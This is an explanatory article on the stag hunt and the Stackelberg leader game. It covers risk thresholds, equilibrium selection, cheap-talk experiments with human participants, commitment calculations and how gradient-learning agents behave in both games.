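# Stag hunts and Stackelberg leader games: coordination and leadership among learning agents

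## The two games and the agents that play them

The stag hunt and the Stackelberg leader game come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each game has two players with two actions apiece, and an outcome that both players prefer to the one they are likely to reach. In the stag hunt, cooperating together gives the best result but cooperating alone gives the worst, so cautious players settle for less. In the leader game, one player could improve the result for both if it could commit to an action it would otherwise never choose.

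Both games can be written in a few lines, which makes them useful to people who train several learning agents together, because they can trace a learning rule's errors by hand. In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran three established learning rules on both games, 100 times each, and on average all three finished close to the worse outcome.

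### The stag hunt

Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the story in 1755, in his *Discourse on Inequality*. A party of hunters is after a deer, and every man knows that he must keep to his post. A hare runs past, and the man who sees it goes after it. The John Templeton Foundation, in *all the worlds a stag*, quotes the ending: having caught his hare, the man "would have cared very little" that his companions had lost their prey. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, calls this "a story that became a game" and points out how much Rousseau left open, such as what a hare is worth beside a share of the deer. A payoff table settles that by putting in numbers:

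| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | −10, 3 |
| Hare | 3, −10 | 1, 1 |

The row player picks a row and the column player picks a column, without seeing each other's choice beforehand. The cell where the two cross holds their payoffs, with the row player's first. For example, a player who hunts stag while the partner hunts hare loses 10, and the partner gets 3.

The payoffs come from *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), and Qiao and colleagues use the same ones. Only the order of the payoffs makes the game a stag hunt. Hunting stag together must give a player more than taking the hare while the partner hunts stag. Taking the hare in that case must give at least as much as when both hunt hare, and hunting stag alone must give the least. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses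 a table with the same order, in which a lone stag hunter still gets 1 and a hare always brings 3. The payoffs are the first thing to look up because two teams can both report on "the stag hunt" even though an agent that misjudges its partner loses almost nothing in one experiment and a great deal in the other.

A player's *best response* is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the partner hunts stag, the best response is to hunt stag, which gives 4 rather than 3 for hare. If the partner hunts hare, it is to hunt hare, which gives 1 rather than −10 for stag. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which every player is best-responding, so no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The mismatched cells are not, because the lone stag hunter could go from −10 to 1 by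 switching to hare, and the hare hunter could go from 3 to 4 by switching to stag.

Joint stag is the *payoff-dominant equilibrium* of the two, meaning that it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium. The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't favour it. Garrido-Merchán states that definition in terms of training: agents are in equilibrium if, with the other agents' policies held fixed, no agent's improvement step changes anything. This condition tests whether the policies are consistent with each other, not how well the agents are doing, so a pair of hunters that "converged to a Nash equilibrium" may be earning 4 each or 1 each.

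So far each player has chosen a single action, which game theorists call a pure strategy. A player with a *mixed strategy* chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability 0.8. Hunting stag then gives an average payoff of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1.2, and hunting hare gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, so hare is the better choice even though the partner usually cooperates. If the probability rises to 0.95, stag becomes the better choice, with an average payoff of 3.3 compared with 2.9 for hare.

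The two actions have the same expected payoff when the partner hunts stag with some probability between 0.8 and 0.95. If both players hunt stag with that probability, neither can gain by changing, so the game has a third equilibrium, a mixed one. Each player's expected payoff there is less than 4, so joint stag remains payoff-dominant. The mixed equilibrium is useful because it shows how confident a player must be in the partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. Risk dominance, an alternative to payoff dominance for ranking equilibria, depends on the same threshold.

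### The leader game

In the leader game the row player chooses between U (up) and D (down), and the column player between L (left) and R (right):

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| D | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

When the column player plays L, the row player gets 2 from D and 1 from U. When the column player plays R, the row player gets 4 from D and 3 from U. D is better by exactly 1 against L, R, or any mixture of the two, so U is never a best response. The column player can work this out too. Against D, it gets 1 from L and 0 from R, so it plays L. The only Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, is therefore (D, L), with payoffs of 2 and 1.

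Yet (U, R) gives the row player 3 and the column player 2, which is more for both. It cannot be the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it is not an equilibrium. The column player has no reason to deviate, since against U it gets 2 from R and nothing from L. But the row player can get 4 instead of 3 by switching to D, which leaves the column player with nothing. A column player who expects this switch does not choose R.

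The row player can do better if it can make a *commitment*, which means visibly binding itself to a strategy before the column player chooses. If it committed to U, the column player would respond with R, and the row player would get 3 instead of 2. The player that commits is called the *leader*, and the player that responds is called the *follower*.

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the idea in his 1934 book on markets, *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*. Two firms sell the same good and each decides how much to produce. In many such markets, a firm does better if it fixes its quantity first and the other firm has to respond. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, work out the profits when the price falls linearly as output rises. If the two firms have equal costs and the highest price any buyer would pay exceeds the cost of one unit by 12, then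 by their formulas each firm earns 16 when both choose at once, while a leader earns 18 and its follower 9. The leader in this market gains partly at the follower's expense, but in the small table above the commitment raises both payoffs.

The name "Stackelberg Leader Game" follows Qiao and colleagues' work on differentiable games (explained below), which credits the game to the 1999 journal version of *Endogenous Stackelberg leadership*. That paper matches the game's theme more closely than its payoffs. The two-by-two table in the 1996 working paper concerns two firms that would both like to lead, and each has to decide whether to commit or wait. The four payoff pairs above were in print by 2008, when *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues) adapted them from an earlier paper to explain why moving first can help. Paruchuri and colleagues were studying patrols, including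 those at Los Angeles International Airport. A robber or an attacker can watch the patrols before choosing a target, so the patrol schedule works as a commitment whether or not the guards think of it that way.

### Policies, gradient steps and basins of attraction

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. For an agent that plays one of these games once, the policy is a single number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of hunting stag or of playing U. Even a large neural network's parameters affect the game only through this probability. An evaluator who cannot look inside the network can still estimate the probability by posing the same choice many times and counting how often the network chooses that action.

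Two policies are two numbers, and together they fix both players' expected payoffs. If both hunters independently choose stag with probability 0.8, they hunt stag together 64% of the time, fail to match 32% of the time and both take hares the remaining 4%, which comes to 1.48 each. Nudge either probability and the payoffs change smoothly. That smoothness makes the game a *differentiable game*: each player controls some parameters, and its payoff is a smooth function of everybody's parameters. (Papers in this field usually write about losses, which are payoffs with the sign reversed, so a loss of −4 is a payoff of 4.)

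The *gradient* is the slope of an agent's expected payoff as the agent's own parameters change. In a two-by-two stag hunt, shifting a little probability from hare to stag replaces some of hare's expected payoff with stag's, so the slope is stag's expected payoff minus hare's. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability 0.8, it is 1.2 − 2.6 = −1.4. In a *gradient step*, the agent multiplies the slope by a small step size and adds the result to its current probability, which moves its policy slightly in the direction of higher expected payoff. With a step size of 0.1, a hunter who also starts at 0.8 moves to 0.66. In standard training, as Tang and colleagues describe it, agents estimate their slopes through *self-play*, take a gradient step, and repeat until nothing changes. In self-play, an agent plays against copies of itself or against agents with the same learning rule.

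An agent that works this way is a *gradient learner*. It treats its partner as fixed while it computes its slope, although the partner is learning too. Garrido-Merchán considers this a common confusion in the field, because treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when they are frozen but incorrect when they all change at once during training.

If two hunters both start with a 0.8 probability of hunting stag, the first step takes them to 0.66. Each now faces a less reliable partner, so the slope steepens to −3.08, and the second step takes them to about 0.35. The third takes them to zero, so both always hunt hare. If they had started at 0.95, the slope would have been +0.4, the first step would have taken them to 0.99, and the second to certain stag. Programs often store the log-odds of an action instead of its probability, because log-odds can take any value and need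 no cut-off at 0 and 1. This changes how fast the probabilities move, but not the sign of each agent's slope.

An outcome's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that outcome. In the stag hunt, these policies can be drawn as points in a square, with the row player's starting probability of playing stag along one edge and the column player's along the other. Part of the square leads to joint stag and part to joint hare; the start at 0.95 for both players lies in the stag basin and the start at 0.8 in the hare basin. Training usually begins from random parameters, so the share of the square that a basin covers is a fair guide to how often learners reach its outcome. Tang and colleagues argue that the stag basin can be very small. The basins depend on the learning rule as well as the payoffs, so the same start can lead to a different outcome under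 a different rule.

In the leader game, ordinary gradient learning leads to D and L from every starting point. This happens even when the players start near the good outcome, with the row player choosing U and the column player choosing R, each with probability 0.9. The row player's payoff from U is always 1 lower than from D, so with a step size of 0.1 its probability of U falls by 0.1 at every step until, after nine steps, it plays D for certain. The column player moves towards R, or stays there, for the first six steps, because R is its best response as long as the probability of U is above one third. From the seventh step on, its gradient points towards L, and after the eighteenth it always plays L.

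### Two failures and their remedies

Stag hunters who settle on hare have reached the worse of two equilibria. The better one, where both hunt stag, is stable because each hunter's gradient there points towards more stag. A builder only has to get the agents into its basin of attraction once, perhaps with a better starting point or temporary help.

The leader game has no better equilibrium for the players to reach. Even if they start at (U, R), gradient learning moves them away from it. The row player lacks a way to commit to U. According to *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017), a Stackelberg model requires that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment before moving. A promise to play U does not meet this requirement, because D gives the row player a higher payoff once the column player believes the promise. Whatever holds the row player to U must stay in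 place for as long as the agents keep learning.

This suggests testing any proposed remedy by training the agents with it, then removing it and continuing to train. The hunters should keep playing joint stag unless noise in the learning moves them back into the other basin, but play should move away from (U, R) once the remedy is gone.

Someone who builds or evaluates learning agents can calculate from the payoffs, without a training run, how sure a hunter must be of its partner before stag is worth the risk and what a leader would gain by committing. The next question is usually where ordinary gradient learners will end up, given the policies they are likely to start from. If the prediction is disappointing, the builder can change the learning rule so that each agent accounts for what the other is about to learn, change the rewards or the data, or change the order of play so that one agent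 actually moves first. Language model agents may never take a gradient step in the game, so an evaluator has to have them play a stag hunt and count how often they choose each action.

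## Judging from the payoffs how risky cooperation is

In the stag hunt above, hunting stag becomes the better choice once a player's confidence that its partner will hunt stag passes a threshold between 80% and 95%. That threshold depends only on the four payoffs, so a builder can calculate it before training anything. Let *a* be each player's payoff when both hunt stag, *b* the payoff for taking the hare while the partner hunts stag, *c* the payoff for hunting stag while the partner takes the hare, and *d* each player's payoff when both take hares. In this game, these are 4, 3, −10 and 1.

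### The risk threshold

If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, stag pays *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* on average and hare pays *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Stag is the better choice when

*p*(*a* − *b*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*).

On the left is the advantage of stag when the partner turns up, and on the right its disadvantage when the partner doesn't, each weighted by its probability. Solving for *p* gives

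*p* > (*d* − *c*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)).

The fraction on the right is the *risk threshold*. In the running example, the advantage is 1 and the disadvantage is 11, so the threshold is 11/12, or 91.7%. A hunter who is 90% sure that the partner will hunt stag should take the hare, which pays 2.8 on average, compared with 2.6 for stag.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, derive the same critical probability and point out that it depends on *b* and *c*, which players receive in neither equilibrium. Comparing only the equilibrium payoffs, 4 and 1, therefore doesn't show how risky hunting is. Changing *c*, the payoff for hunting alone, can shift the critical probability a great deal without changing the equilibria. The table varies *c* and keeps *a*, *b* and *d* fixed; its values of −5, −20, −50 and −100 are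 ones that Tang and colleagues used in their training runs.

| Payoff for hunting stag alone (*c*) | Disadvantage (*d* − *c*) | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| −5 | 6 | 85.7% |
| −10 | 11 | 91.7% |
| −20 | 21 | 95.5% |
| −50 | 51 | 98.1% |
| −100 | 101 | 99.0% |

The 50% row shows which equilibrium is *risk-dominant*, a concept John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better choice when the partner is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner in the running game, stag has an expected payoff of −3 and hare has an expected payoff of 2, so joint hare is risk-dominant.

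Harsanyi and Selten's criterion can also be stated in terms of deviation losses, meaning what a player loses by switching away from an equilibrium while the other player does not. A player loses 4 − 3 = 1 by leaving joint stag and 1 − (−10) = 11 by leaving joint hare. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) state the rule as choosing the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses. Here the products are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 11 × 11 = 121 for hare. The multiplication matters only when the players have different payoffs. In a symmetric game, comparing 1 with 11 is enough. These are the same two differences used to calculate the threshold, so hare has the larger loss exactly when the threshold is above one half.

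The direction of these quantities varies between papers, so it is worth checking. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, report the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is one minus the risk threshold and equals 1/12 for the running game. In a footnote, Peysakhovich and Lerer reverse the direction and call hunting risk-dominant when the critical probability is above one half.

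The threshold also doesn't reflect how much better joint stag is than joint hare. Subtracting 2 from both *a* and *b* makes the payoffs 2, 1, −10 and 1. The threshold is still 11/12, but joint stag is now worth only 1 more than joint hare, down from 3 more. The two criteria differ on whether that change should matter to players.

### The case for each criterion

A hunter who knows the threshold still has to decide how much confidence in the partner is reasonable. Harsanyi and Selten originally applied payoff dominance first and used risk dominance only when payoff dominance didn't settle the choice. Van Damme and Carlsson trace the intuition for this order to Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. The hunters know they would persuade each other to hunt stag if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking.

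Van Damme and Carlsson don't find this convincing, because it comes close to assuming that the two hunters decide as a group, when each decides alone. They offer a bet as a test of intuition. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same bet, and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. The threshold is 90%, a little lower than in the running game, and they expect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

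Harsanyi and Selten knew that their ranking was open to question. In a passage of their book quoted in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), they concede that free communication may not be enough to produce the better equilibrium, so a theorist who wants payoff dominance has to write it into the definition of rationality. By 1993 Harsanyi had dropped payoff dominance. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) quotes his decision to "use only risk dominance as choice criterion", which he attributed to an argument by Robert Aumann about promises.

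Risk dominance assumes, without justification, that a hunter considers the partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) found a way to derive that belief. A *global game* is a game whose payoffs the players observe with slight errors. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, give an investment example that can be restated as a stag hunt. Suppose that joint stag pays each hunter θ, hunting stag alone pays θ − 1, and hunting hare always pays 0. The risk threshold is then 1 − θ. If θ is above 1, stag is better whatever the partner does, and if θ is below 0, hare is. For values in between, joint stag and joint hare are both equilibria.

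Now let each hunter see θ with a small private error. A hunter's best estimate of θ is the number it sees, and it considers the partner's number equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A hunter who sees a number below 0 takes the hare, since stag looks like a loss even if the partner joins in.
2. A hunter who sees a number just above 0 can work out step 1. There is almost an even chance that the partner saw a number below 0 and will take the hare. Stag's expected payoff is the number seen minus the probability that the partner takes the hare, or roughly 0 − 0.5, so this hunter takes the hare as well.
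3. Each hunter can work out step 2 about the other, which rules out stag for slightly higher numbers, and so on. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the range of numbers that lead to hare extends to 0 at first, then to about 0.15, 0.25 and 0.31, and eventually to 0.5.
4. The same reasoning runs downwards from 1. A hunter who sees more than 1 hunts stag, a hunter who sees slightly less has at least an even chance of company, and the range that leads to stag grows until it also reaches 0.5.

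A hunter who sees exactly 0.5 thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, so stag's expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as hare's. This cut-off doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so even hunters who know the payoffs almost perfectly choose stag only when θ is above 0.5, which is when stag is risk-dominant. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that risk dominance decides the outcome in two-by-two games generally as the errors vanish. With a threshold of 11/12, hunters who reason this way take the hare.

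The proof works only if there is some possibility, however remote, that the payoffs make one action better regardless of what the partner does. Otherwise step 1 cannot start. The proof also seems to require players to reason at length about each other's reasoning, but Morris and Shin point out that they can skip this, because a hunter who assumes the partner is equally likely to choose either action, and best-responds, makes the same choices. A more serious limitation is that the result depends on what the players are unsure about. Van Damme and Carlsson warn that other forms of payoff uncertainty can give very different results.

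Risk dominance is even harder to judge for teams of three or more, because its definitions can disagree, so calling an outcome "risk-dominant" is ambiguous unless the definition is given. Suppose three hunters must all turn up for a deer worth 1 to each, a failed hunt is worth nothing, and a hare is worth a fixed amount. By Harsanyi and Selten's definition, stag is risk-dominant if the hare is worth less than about 0.38. The limit is one third under the global-game method and one half under a rule by the economist Werner Güth. Having more than two actions adds a further complication. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that small errors still leave a single outcome in a broad class of larger games, but which outcome may depend on the fine details of the errors.

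### Whether a promise to hunt stag helps

If the partner's unreliability is the only problem, the hunters might try talking first. Game theorists call this *cheap talk* when the messages don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. Aumann argued in 1990 that cheap talk cannot help in some stag hunts, including the running game. A hunter who intends to take the hare gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and only 1 if the partner also takes a hare. That hunter will therefore promise to hunt stag to get the partner to do so, and an honest stag hunter will make the same promise. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

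The objection holds only if *b* is greater than *d*. If hunting hare gives the same payoff whatever the partner does, a hare hunter gains nothing from a false promise.

Joseph Farrell had already suggested in 1988 that Aumann's objection is compelling if a player picks an action and then thinks about what to say, but less clear if the message comes first. In 1996, Farrell and Matthew Rabin called a promise self-committing if a sender who expects to be believed does best by keeping it. The promise to hunt stag meets this condition, since a hunter with a trusting partner gets 4 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it. It fails a stricter condition, that the sender should want to be believed only when telling the truth. Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but still suspected that talk would help a good deal. The disagreement comes down to whether the sender expects to be believed.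 A hunter who does has no reason to break the promise, but one who expects suspicion will hunt hare and has no reason to admit it.

Experimenters have tested this with people. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, compared no messages, messages from one player and simultaneous messages from both, in a game where the safe action always paid 800, so Aumann's objection does not apply. Clark and colleagues then ran the same game alongside one with *b* above *d*, with 160 participants in Manchester. Players met a new partner in each of ten rounds, and in half the sessions they began each round by completing the sentence "I intend to choose". The second game is very close to the running one, since subtracting 600 from its payoffs and dividing by 100 gives 4, 3, −6 and 1.

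Charness tested three games with *b* above *d* on students in Barcelona. One randomly chosen player in each pair marked a written message before either player chose. The riskiest of the three games is Aumann's example with the payoffs multiplied by ten.

| Experiment | Risk threshold | *b* above *d*? | Joint stag, no messages | Joint stag, one sender | Joint stag, both send |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
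| Cooper and colleagues | 80% | No | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | 80% | No | 2% | not tested | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | 87.5% | Yes | 5.5% | not tested | 18.5% |
| Charness, riskiest game | 87.5% | Yes | 17% | 86% | not tested |

The Manchester results favour Aumann. Players promised stag about equally often in both games, but when both players in a pair promised it, both kept their word 93% of the time in the first game and 25% of the time in the second. The second game is also slightly riskier, which might explain some of the drop, though behaviour in the two games hardly differed when players couldn't send messages.

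The Barcelona results suggest the opposite at the same threshold. Across Charness's three games, senders who promised stag hunted it 94% of the time. When Charness instead had senders choose their action before writing the message, and everyone knew the order, a promise of stag led to joint stag only 46% of the time. This fits Farrell's suggestion about the order of decisions.

It is hard to say why the two experiments differ so much. Having one sender instead of two probably doesn't explain it by itself, because two senders did better in Cooper and colleagues' game. The Manchester players had somewhat more to gain from misleading a partner, relative to the payoff from hunting stag together, and the Barcelona players were more willing to hunt stag even without messages. A builder can't assume from these results that adding a message channel to a game like the running example will work, and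 whether language models keep such promises has to be tested separately.

### What people do without messages

Dal Bó and colleagues collected data from eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. The share choosing stag rose as the threshold fell, and more steeply once players had some experience, but among games where hare was risk-dominant it ranged from 0% to 90% by the eighth round. These results match neither strict risk dominance, under which the share would jump from 0% to 100% as the threshold fell past one half, nor payoff dominance, under which everyone would always choose stag.

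Their own experiment put sixteen stag hunts on one screen, with a new partner in each of fifteen rounds. The riskiest game, with a threshold of 90.9%, is closest to the running game. In the main version, the share of players choosing stag in this game fell from 40% at the start to 9% in the last round. In the safest game, with a threshold of 23.5%, the share rose from 84% to 97%. In games near the middle, the share followed the threshold much less closely. Only 40% chose stag in the last round of a game where stag was narrowly risk-dominant, while 50% chose it in another game with a threshold of 80%.

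The 9% figure may be too low to guide someone facing a single stag hunt. When Dal Bó and colleagues gave new participants just one of two intermediate games, far more of them chose stag than in the sixteen-game version. Making the single game more complicated, with five actions instead of two, did not bring back the lower rates.

Part of the remaining variation may come from the size of the payoffs, which does not affect the threshold. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, ran three games with the same 80% threshold, each with 64 participants over 75 rounds. The games differed in their optimisation premium, which measures how strongly the payoffs reward a best response and equals (*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*). In one game, a wrong choice reduced a player's payoff by ten times as much as in another, relative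 to the gap between joint stag and joint hare. According to Dal Bó and colleagues' compilation, the share choosing stag fell from 53% in the first round to 31% in the eighth in the game with the larger losses, and from 70% to 55% in the other.

The premium itself was probably not responsible. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* describes a follow-up in which the premium rose while the ratio of stag's payoff range to hare's stayed constant. The premium then had no effect on how often people chose each action. Holding the premium constant and making hare's payoff steadier relative to stag's sharply increased the share of people who chose hare.

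*Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) analysed ten experiments covering 33 games and suggests that the attraction of the better equilibrium matters too. The strongest evidence is a pair of games with the same threshold (about 54%), premium and relative spread of payoffs. By round 75, half the players chose stag in one game and 88% did in the other, where the gap between the payoffs for joint stag and joint hare was larger. It therefore makes sense to report this gap, *a* − *d*, next to the threshold, at least when the players are people or models trained on what people write.

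### Getting the payoffs wrong

All of this assumes that the four payoffs are correct. Real training environments don't come with a payoff table, so builders usually estimate one by fixing a stag-hunting policy and a hare-hunting policy, running every pairing many times, and averaging the rewards. These averages have errors, and the threshold is much more sensitive to errors in some payoffs than in others.

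In the running game, errors in the small difference *a* − *b* matter most. If *b* is really 3.5 instead of 3, the threshold rises from 91.7% to 95.7%. An error of the same size in *c*, from −10 to −10.5, raises it only to 92%. If *a* − *b* is estimated at 1 with a standard error of 0.5, and *d* − *c* is known to be 11, the usual 95% confidence interval for *a* − *b* runs from about 0.02 to 1.98, which puts the threshold anywhere from 85% to almost 100%. Extra simulation runs are therefore most useful for joint stag and for hare against stag, even though the −10 is the most striking number in the table.

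If *b* is greater than *a*, the game is not a stag hunt. With *b* at 4.5, taking the hare is better even when the other player is certain to hunt stag. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The formula gives a required confidence of 11/10.5, or 105%, which is impossible. It should be used only after checking that *a* − *b* and *d* − *c* are both positive.

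The mistake is easy to make because in both games agents fail to cooperate when all of them would be better off if they did. One version of Charness's experiment changed a single payoff, raising the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 80 to 120 while joint cooperation still paid 90. Senders used the same kind of written form that had worked so well in the stag hunts and announced cooperation 80% of the time, but 90% of the choices that followed were defections.

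## Calculating what a leader gains by committing

The students in Charness's experiment could announce cooperation and then defect because their messages weren't binding. A player who commits gives up that freedom. In the leader game, the player gains by giving it up, and the payoff table is enough to calculate how much.

### The leader game by hand

Let *p* be the probability that the row player plays D and *q* the probability that the column player plays L. On average the row player earns

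3 + *p* − 2*q*

and the column player earns

2 − 2*p* − 2*q* + 3*pq*.

The row player gains only 1 by playing D instead of U, but gains 2 if the column player switches from L to R. The row player should therefore be willing to play D less often if that gets the column player to play R.

The column player's payoff changes with *q* at the rate 3*p* − 2, so it prefers L when *p* is above 2/3 and R when *p* is below 2/3. Without a commitment, it expects *p* = 1 and plays L. If the row player leads, it can commit to any *p*, and the column player follows with R whenever *p* is below 2/3. The leader then earns 3 + *p* and the follower earns 2 − 2*p*.

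| Commitment | Probability of D | Follower's response | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | L | 2 | 1 |
| Pure, to U | 0 | R | 3 | 2 |
| Mixed, below one half | 0.4 | R | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Mixed, just under two thirds | 0.667 | R | about 3.67 | about 0.67 |

The leader's best commitment gives the follower 0.67, less than the 1 it would get with no leader. The follower can't be forced below this, because playing L two thirds of the time guarantees it an average of 2/3 whatever the leader does. Each 0.1 that the leader adds to *p* raises its own payoff by 0.1 and lowers the follower's by 0.2. Both players do better than at the equilibrium only while *p* is below one half.

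The Stackelberg outcome of this game therefore depends on whether the leader may randomise. With pure commitments, it is (U, R), which gives the leader 3 and the follower 2. With mixed commitments, the leader gets 3.67 and the follower 0.67. Evaluators who score agents by how close they come to the Stackelberg outcome should specify which one they mean, because a leader with a payoff of 3.6 has done well for itself and badly for its partner.

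A mixed commitment also works only if the follower sees the probabilities but not the action drawn from them. If the follower saw the action, it would respond to D with L and to U with R, and a leader with *p* at 2/3 would average only 2.33. A leader whose actions are visible before the follower moves should always play U.

### The general method

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find the best mixed commitment in any two-player game with finitely many actions. For each of the follower's actions, their method finds the mixed strategy that gives the leader the highest payoff among those to which that action is a best response. The leader's payoff and the best-response conditions are all linear in the leader's probabilities, so each problem is a *linear programme*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The leader then commits to the solution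 with the highest payoff.

The leader game needs two programmes:

- L is a best response when *p* is at least 2/3. The leader earns 1 + *p*, so its best choice is *p* = 1, which pays 2.
- R is a best response when *p* is at most 2/3. The leader earns 3 + *p*, so its best choice is *p* = 2/3, which pays 3.67.

At exactly 2/3, however, the follower is indifferent. If it chooses L, the leader gets 1.67, which is less than it would have earned without committing. Theorists usually assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Without this assumption the game has no best commitment, because the leader can improve on any *p* below 2/3 by moving closer to 2/3. In practice, a leader can avoid depending on the tie-break by choosing *p* slightly below 2/3. At *p* = 0.65 the follower strictly prefers R, and the leader gives up less than 0.02 in payoff.

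The margin should be larger if the payoffs are estimates. If the follower's payoff at (U, R) is actually 1.9 instead of 2, the switching point falls to 65.5%, and the expected payoff of a leader that plays D 66% of the time drops from 3.66 to 1.66. A leader that plays D 60% of the time can expect 3.6 as long as the follower's payoff at (U, R) is above 1.5.

Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, prove that more data does not always fix this. They consider a leader that picks a single action, which the follower sees, and an algorithm that learns both players' payoffs from noisy samples. They assume, pessimistically, that the follower breaks ties against the leader. For any algorithm and any number of samples, there is a game with two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 in which the leader loses at least 0.5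 with a probability of at least one third. This is because no finite sample can distinguish an exact tie in the follower's payoffs from a tiny difference, and the leader's payoff may depend entirely on which it is. If the follower's best action always beats the next best by a clear margin, the problem disappears once the estimates are more precise than that margin. In the leader game, the margins are 2 and 1 after a pure commitment, but zero by construction after the best mixed commitment.

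### When leading cannot hurt

In a two-player game, a leader that may randomise never has to do worse than it would without leading. It can commit to its part of any Nash equilibrium, and the follower's part is then a best response, so the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff if the follower breaks ties in its favour. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove this and extend it to *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own part, and neither player gains by disobeying. Their theorem also covers games with ties, where the leader may have a range of possible payoffs and the comparison is between ranges.

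A short proof shows that a leader who can commit does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) merges the separate linear programmes into one, which finds the best distribution over pairs of actions for the leader to commit to, provided the follower cannot gain by deviating from its recommendation. A correlated equilibrium must meet the same conditions and also ensure that the leader cannot gain by deviating, so it cannot give the leader a higher payoff. The leader doesn't need a mediator to achieve this, because each recommendation to the follower goes with some mixture of the leader's own actions, and the leader can commit to whichever mixture gives it the highest payoff.

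These results depend on three conditions. First, the leader must be able to randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the other player's payoffs are the reverse. In equilibrium both choose heads half the time and average zero, but a leader that commits to heads loses every time. Second, there must be only one follower. With three or more players, von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions no longer hold. Third, the leader needs the full range of commitments. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study leaders that can only commit to staying within certain sets of actions. Depending on the sets available, such a leader can get less than its lowest payoff when both players move at once.

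Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016) show in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* that if a game has no ties of the kind that cause problems for Bai and colleagues, and the best commitment is a single action, then the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. When the follower strictly prefers its response, the leader can move a little probability to another action without changing that response. Some such move would raise the leader's payoff unless its original action was already a best response. U therefore could never be the best commitment in the leader game, but hunting stag can be in the stag hunt, because joint stag is an equilibrium.

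### Leading in the stag hunt

Suppose one hunter, the leader, commits to hunting stag with probability *s*, and the other sees this before choosing. If *s* is above the risk threshold of 11/12, the follower hunts stag too and the leader earns 3 + *s*. If *s* is below the threshold, the follower takes the hare and the leader earns 1 − 11*s*. The leader can earn at most 4 in the first case, with *s* = 1, and at most 1 in the second, with *s* = 0. It therefore commits to stag, the follower does the same, and both earn 4.

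Committing to stag removes the coordination problem, because the follower can see what the leader is doing and no longer has to guess. It doesn't matter which hunter leads. Both hunters' payoffs rise from 1 to 4, whereas in the leader game the leader's best commitment comes at the follower's expense. The leader also has no incentive to break its commitment once the follower has chosen stag.

The leader has to commit almost completely. A leader that hunts stag 95% of the time earns 3.95. At 90%, the follower takes the hare and the leader averages −8.9. Many learning agents sometimes choose an action at random to explore. If a stag-hunting leader does this 10% of the time, it takes the hare in 5% of rounds and the follower still hunts stag. At 20%, it takes the hare in 10% of rounds, and a follower that knows the odds will not hunt stag.

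### Noisy and costly observation

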